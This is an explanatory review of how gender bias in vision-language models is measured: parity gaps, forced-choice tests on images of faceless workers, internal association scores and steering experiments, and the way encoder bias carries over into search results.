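The parity gap partly avoids this criticism because it measures how the model uses two words and needs no gender label for any person. A tester can find that a model scores "man" higher than "woman" on pictures without people without assuming anything about how many genders there are or how to recognise them.

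The defence is weaker for the roughly one in six ImageNet images that show a face. The classifier scores those people as "man" or "woman", even if the researchers keep only the average. Removing these images would avoid this. The defence also doesn't answer the charge of omission, because a model could treat "man" and "woman" equally and hardly ever use a word for anyone else.

A third gender label would make that visible in the representation bias, but not in the parity gap. If the average probabilities were 0.58 for "man", 0.40 for "woman" and 0.02 for "nonbinary person", the parity gap would be 0.18, because it compares only the first two. With a target of one third for each label, representation bias would be 0.31, all of it from "nonbinary person".

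That 0.31 would be hard to interpret. "Nonbinary person" is a longer and much rarer phrase than "man", so part of its low score could come from the wording, as with the aircraft named without its manufacturer. The target of one third is also debatable, because it assumes that the classifier should favor none of the three labels, and it would be far too high as an estimate of the share of people who are nonbinary. Comparing "nonbinary person" with phrases of the same form, such as "male person" and "female person", would at least reduce the effect of the wording.

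## People of unclear gender: what models say and what they encode

A photograph of a firefighter in full gear may give no sign of the person's gender, so "person" is a correct description, while "man" and "woman" are guesses. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four chat models that accept images on pictures like this. In open descriptions the models mostly wrote "person", but when they had to guess, they usually answered "male", even for hairdressers and babysitters. However, measurements inside the models showed that some of these pictures leaned female in the middle of the network.

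### An open question and a forced choice

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate images of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. A human annotator checked every image and discarded any with visible gender markers. This left more than 800 images, usually 60 per occupation. The chat models were Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL2.5, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters that anyone can download.

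Each model received two prompts for each image. One was "Describe what this person is doing". The other was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", with an instruction to answer in one word.

The two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender in response to the open prompt. LLaVA mentioned it more often, calling 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the maids and cleaners male. In the forced choice, all four models strongly defaulted to "male". The table gives the percentage of "male" answers for ten of the occupations and the percentage of US workers in each who are women.

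| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 85 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
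| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| Average of all 15 | 58 | 76 | 76 | 88 | 82 |

Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four models mostly answered "female".

The gender makeup of these jobs can't explain the male default. Always guessing the more common gender in each occupation would give "male" for six of the 15 occupations, or 40% of the images, but the models answered "male" for 76% to 88%. The gender makeup of pictures of these jobs might explain more of it, but the study did not measure that.

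Like the preference rate, the forced choice does not measure how strong a preference is. The prompt also names "male" first, which may affect the answers, and the study reports no version with the order reversed. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) tested seven models that read images and found that reversing a list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of their answers on most datasets. An effect of this size could change the majority answer for preschool teachers. It would not explain why Qwen2-VL answered "male" for 88% of hairdressers and only 12% of makeup artists, since the prompt was the same for both.

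Gemini drew the workers, and it may tend to give faceless workers broad shoulders or short hair, which a single annotator might not count as gender markers. If so, "male" would partly be a reasonable reading of the picture. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses, and got similar answers. But they used only about ten photographs per occupation and did not include hairdressers or babysitters, for whom the male default is most surprising.

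Asking the model to explain its guess did not remove the default either. For a picture of a florist, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the occupation is not gender-specific, and guessed "male". The researchers conclude that the model has learned the stereotype and overrides it. But a model's written reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer, so it makes sense to examine the network's internals.

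### A score for internal associations

A chat model of this kind turns a picture into a series of image tokens, which are vectors that each represent a small patch. These pass through the same layers as the words of the prompt, and each layer changes them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues measure how strongly an image token is associated with gender at a given layer, using what they call the Latent Association Leaning Score:

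1. They make two equally long lists of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", and use the chat model to compute vectors for them. Female words count as +1 and male words as −1.
2. They take the vector of one image token at the chosen layer and project it into the same space as the word vectors.
3. They find the 20 word vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it and average their values. If 14 are female and 6 are male, the token's score is (14 − 6)/20 = +0.4.
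4. For the whole picture, they average the scores of the 5% of tokens that are furthest from zero. On pictures with visible gender, a share of 5% to 7% predicted the gender best.

The projection in step 2 comes from *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which compares image tokens with the vectors a language model computes for words in full sentences. Across 15 models, an average of 68% of image tokens had a close match that described the picture, according to an AI judge. Two older methods, which use single words without context, reached 32% and 24%.

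The score counts which words are nearest but ignores how much nearer they are, so every picture could get a male score if the male word vectors were slightly closer to images in general. Marin-Llobet and colleagues checked for this by scoring ten pictures without people. The mean was +0.001 and the standard deviation 0.005, on a scale from −1 to +1. When they added a man to an empty kitchen, a male-leaning area appeared where he stood, and adding a woman had the opposite effect.

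This check is the part of the study closest to the test on random images. The standard deviation is so small that every picture must have scored close to zero, so the near-zero mean does not hide opposite stereotypes, as classifier C's does. But the check used only ten pictures, and kitchens and building sites contain background cues like those that helped other classifiers guess a hidden person's gender. Either these chat models mainly associate gender with people and their clothes, or the score is not sensitive enough to detect weaker associations with objects.

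The researchers also compared the score with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the model's internal vectors. They trained the probe on 200 pictures with visible gender, where it was 97% accurate at an early layer. On the ambiguous pictures, its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the score (p = 0.003). The probe's predictions and the score thus share about 27% of their variation, and the p-value implies that the comparison used only about 30 data points. The two measures seem to reflect some of the same information, but the score for a single picture is not precise.

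### Female signals that fade before the answer

Marin-Llobet and colleagues sorted the occupations by their score in the middle layers and by the majority answer of the four models together. Examples of each combination are below.

| Score in the middle layers | Mostly "male" answers | Mostly "female" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Female-leaning | florist, hairdresser, babysitter, preschool teacher | nurse, makeup artist |
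| Male-leaning | firefighter, construction worker, maid or cleaner | none |

The models' answers differ most from their internal associations for florists and hairdressers. Representations of these pictures lean female halfway through the network, but the lean shrinks sharply in the last layers and sometimes becomes male. For nurses and makeup artists, the female lean is stronger and lasts to the end, although it also weakens. For firefighters, the male lean lasts through the whole network and often grows. The pattern is similar in all four models but milder in LLaVA, where the female lean shrinks towards zero without becoming male.

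The researchers describe this as a filter that suppresses only female associations. They cite the empty cell in the table as support, since no occupation that leaned male internally got mostly "female" answers. But this is weak evidence, because only nurses and makeup artists got mostly "female" answers, so only they could have filled the cell. Occupations in different columns can also have similar answers. Across the four models, 43% of the answers for nurses were "male", compared with 53% for preschool teachers.

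The projection could also distort the pattern. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues reported that in three models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, a few text vectors became the nearest neighbours of most image tokens regardless of the picture. If the vectors for male words did this in the last layers, the score would drift towards "male" for every occupation. That would not easily explain why the score for nurses still leans female at the end, but it could exaggerate the drop for florists. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested how much their results depend on the projection.

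Two experiments that changed the internal vectors give better evidence that the associations affect the answer. In the first, the researchers calculated a gender direction by subtracting the average vector of the male words from that of the female words, then removed it from the image tokens at a middle layer of Qwen2-VL. With 20 pictures of each occupation, the share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. In the second, they added a female direction to the internal vectors for pictures from three occupations that usually got "male" answers, and the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

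In the first experiment, removing information about gender made most of the answers for nurses "male", which suggests that the model falls back on "male" when it has less evidence. One would expect an indifferent model's answers to move closer to an even split instead. This result comes from one model and a small number of pictures.

Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to create the pattern. The version of Qwen2-VL without this training has the same female peak in the middle layers, followed by a milder drop. The drop also seems specific to pictures. When the instruction-trained version received only the name of an occupation, such as "nurse" or "florist", the female association grew stronger in the last layers.

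Clothing also affects the score. Pictures of nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female lean of those in blue scrubs, and a pink hat roughly halved the male lean of construction workers. Some of the differences between occupations could therefore come from the clothing colours Gemini chose.

*Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (Lan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch when chat models could answer "both" or "equal" to questions such as which gender would do a better job in a given occupation. The models often chose a neutral answer while giving skewed probabilities to the different groups. Fairness was highest in the middle layers and fell in the final ones.

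Neutral answers to one kind of question are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't favor either gender. Qwen2-VL's open descriptions alone gave no reason to expect that it would call 88% of hairdressers male.

### From the encoder to search results

A bias inside a model can also matter when the model never writes an answer, since applications such as image search can compare an encoder's vectors directly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues searched a small gallery of men and women for the nearest neighbours of their ambiguous pictures. About 70% to 80% of the neighbours of florists and preschool teachers were women, which matches the internal score rather than the "male" answers. The researchers call the result preliminary. The women in the gallery were in indoor service settings and the men were doing physical work outdoors, so the pictures may have matched because of the scene.

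In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied the link between encoder bias and search results much more thoroughly. They tested BLIP-2 and two sizes of CLIP without further training. They compared Asian, Black and White men and women, using photographs of the faces of people who had stated their own race and gender.

One of their experiments measured whether a photograph's association with pleasant or unpleasant words predicts which words a search returns for it. For each photograph, they calculated

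effect size = (average similarity to 25 pleasant words − average similarity to 25 unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all 50 similarities

They put each word in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy". For each photograph, they retrieved the closest 500 of about 20,000 sentences and averaged the pleasantness ratings that people had given to the words in them. They then calculated the rank correlation between this average and the effect size across 1,000 photographs of the same group.

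They ran eight such experiments. Some started from text instead of images, and some measured how often a search returned a particular group. The average across 114 correlations was 0.83, with a spread of ±0.10. Forty-two of those correlations were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments on social bias had averages between 0.78 and 0.91, so the baselines do not account for the high overall average.

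The link was weaker for some groups. In BLIP-2, when text about a group retrieved pictures of varying pleasantness, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. In one experiment, the correlation was higher in the larger CLIP model than in the smaller one (0.88 versus 0.78 for White women).

High correlations are unsurprising here because the encoder's similarities determine both the effect size and the search results. A photograph close to the 25 most pleasant words is usually close to other pleasant words too. Ghate and colleagues argue that the result is still informative because the correlation differs so much between groups, but they acknowledge that this does not fully establish cause and effect.

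To get 1,000 photographs per group, the researchers blended pairs of faces from a collection of 597 people, which included only about 100 Black men. The photographs were therefore less varied than photographs of 1,000 different people would be. The words were all English, and both the faces and the other pictures came from American collections.

Despite these limits, the study gives a good reason to examine encoders themselves. A search engine built on CLIP has no chat model to replace "man" with "person", so a chat model's neutral answers would be weak evidence of how a search engine with the same encoder behaves.

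### Comparing one model with another

Researchers use the parity gap mainly to compare models, but the correlations in this study compare photographs within one model, so they do not show that a model with a lower bias score gives fairer search results than one with a higher score. If one encoder associated every photograph of a group more strongly with unpleasant words than another did, its internal scores and search results could both be worse while the correlation stayed the same.

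Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found no reliable link between a CLIP model's bias and the bias of a system built on it. They connected each of ten CLIP models, with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, to the same language model and trained only the connection. They then measured bias in the combined systems' captions and answers. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

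With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the tests could have missed a moderate link. Any link may also be weak because the ten systems represented images in almost the same way after training. Ramos and colleagues found that the average similarity between the systems' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, presumably because each connection had to suit the same language model.

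The two studies are compatible because they concern different uses of the image encoder. A search system compares the encoder's vectors, so it inherits the encoder's associations directly. A chat model processes those vectors further, which may weaken or replace the associations. *GenderBias-VL* (2024) also supports this distinction. It found stronger gender bias in several CLIP models than in chat models, and different behaviour even when a chat model and a CLIP model shared an image encoder.

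Ramos and colleagues also found that the choice of pictures changes which models look biased. Of 29 models, one had the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole collection of photographs but the highest on pictures of guitars. The models' ranking on pictures of sports was unrelated to their ranking on the whole collection (correlation −0.01). Ramos and colleagues measured how well the models matched captions to pictures of men and women, not the parity gap, but the same could happen with any average over many kinds of pictures.

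Some of the retrieval study's researchers had earlier compared far more encoders. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training data predicted bias best, while the number of parameters and the amount of data had no significant effect. They related bias to accuracy rather than to biased search results. When they compared pictures of men and women with pleasant and unpleasant words, the more accurate models associated women less strongly with pleasantness, relative to men (a correlation of −0.51), so even the direction of a gender bias depends on what a test compares.

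### Unclear figures and the parity gap

Neither the study of faceless workers nor the retrieval study measured the parity gap on random images, so neither shows whether models with a small gap also have a weak male default for people of unclear gender. The study of faceless workers also tested only chat models, not contrastive classifiers such as SigLIP. The closest result for contrastive models comes from *VisoGender*, which used gender-neutral queries such as "the doctor and their patient". The models mostly ranked pictures of masculine-looking people higher, but the people pictured had a visible gender presentation.

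A male default for unclear figures could easily go unnoticed in a random sample. Suppose that 2% of the images show a person of unclear gender, and that a classifier gives "man" a probability of 0.9 for all of them. If the gap on all other images is zero, the total is

0.02 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.016

This is within the sampling error of about 0.02 for 8,000 images. The classifier would look almost perfectly balanced even though it strongly favoured "man" for every person whose gender was not visible.

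Researchers could easily test contrastive models such as SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on the pictures of faceless workers, first with "man" and "woman" as the only labels and then with "person" as a third. On random images, SigLIP 2 has a much smaller preference between the gender words than SigLIP. If its preference were also much smaller for the faceless workers, the improvement would extend to people. If both models favoured "man" equally often for the workers, the smaller preference on random images would mostly reflect pictures of objects.
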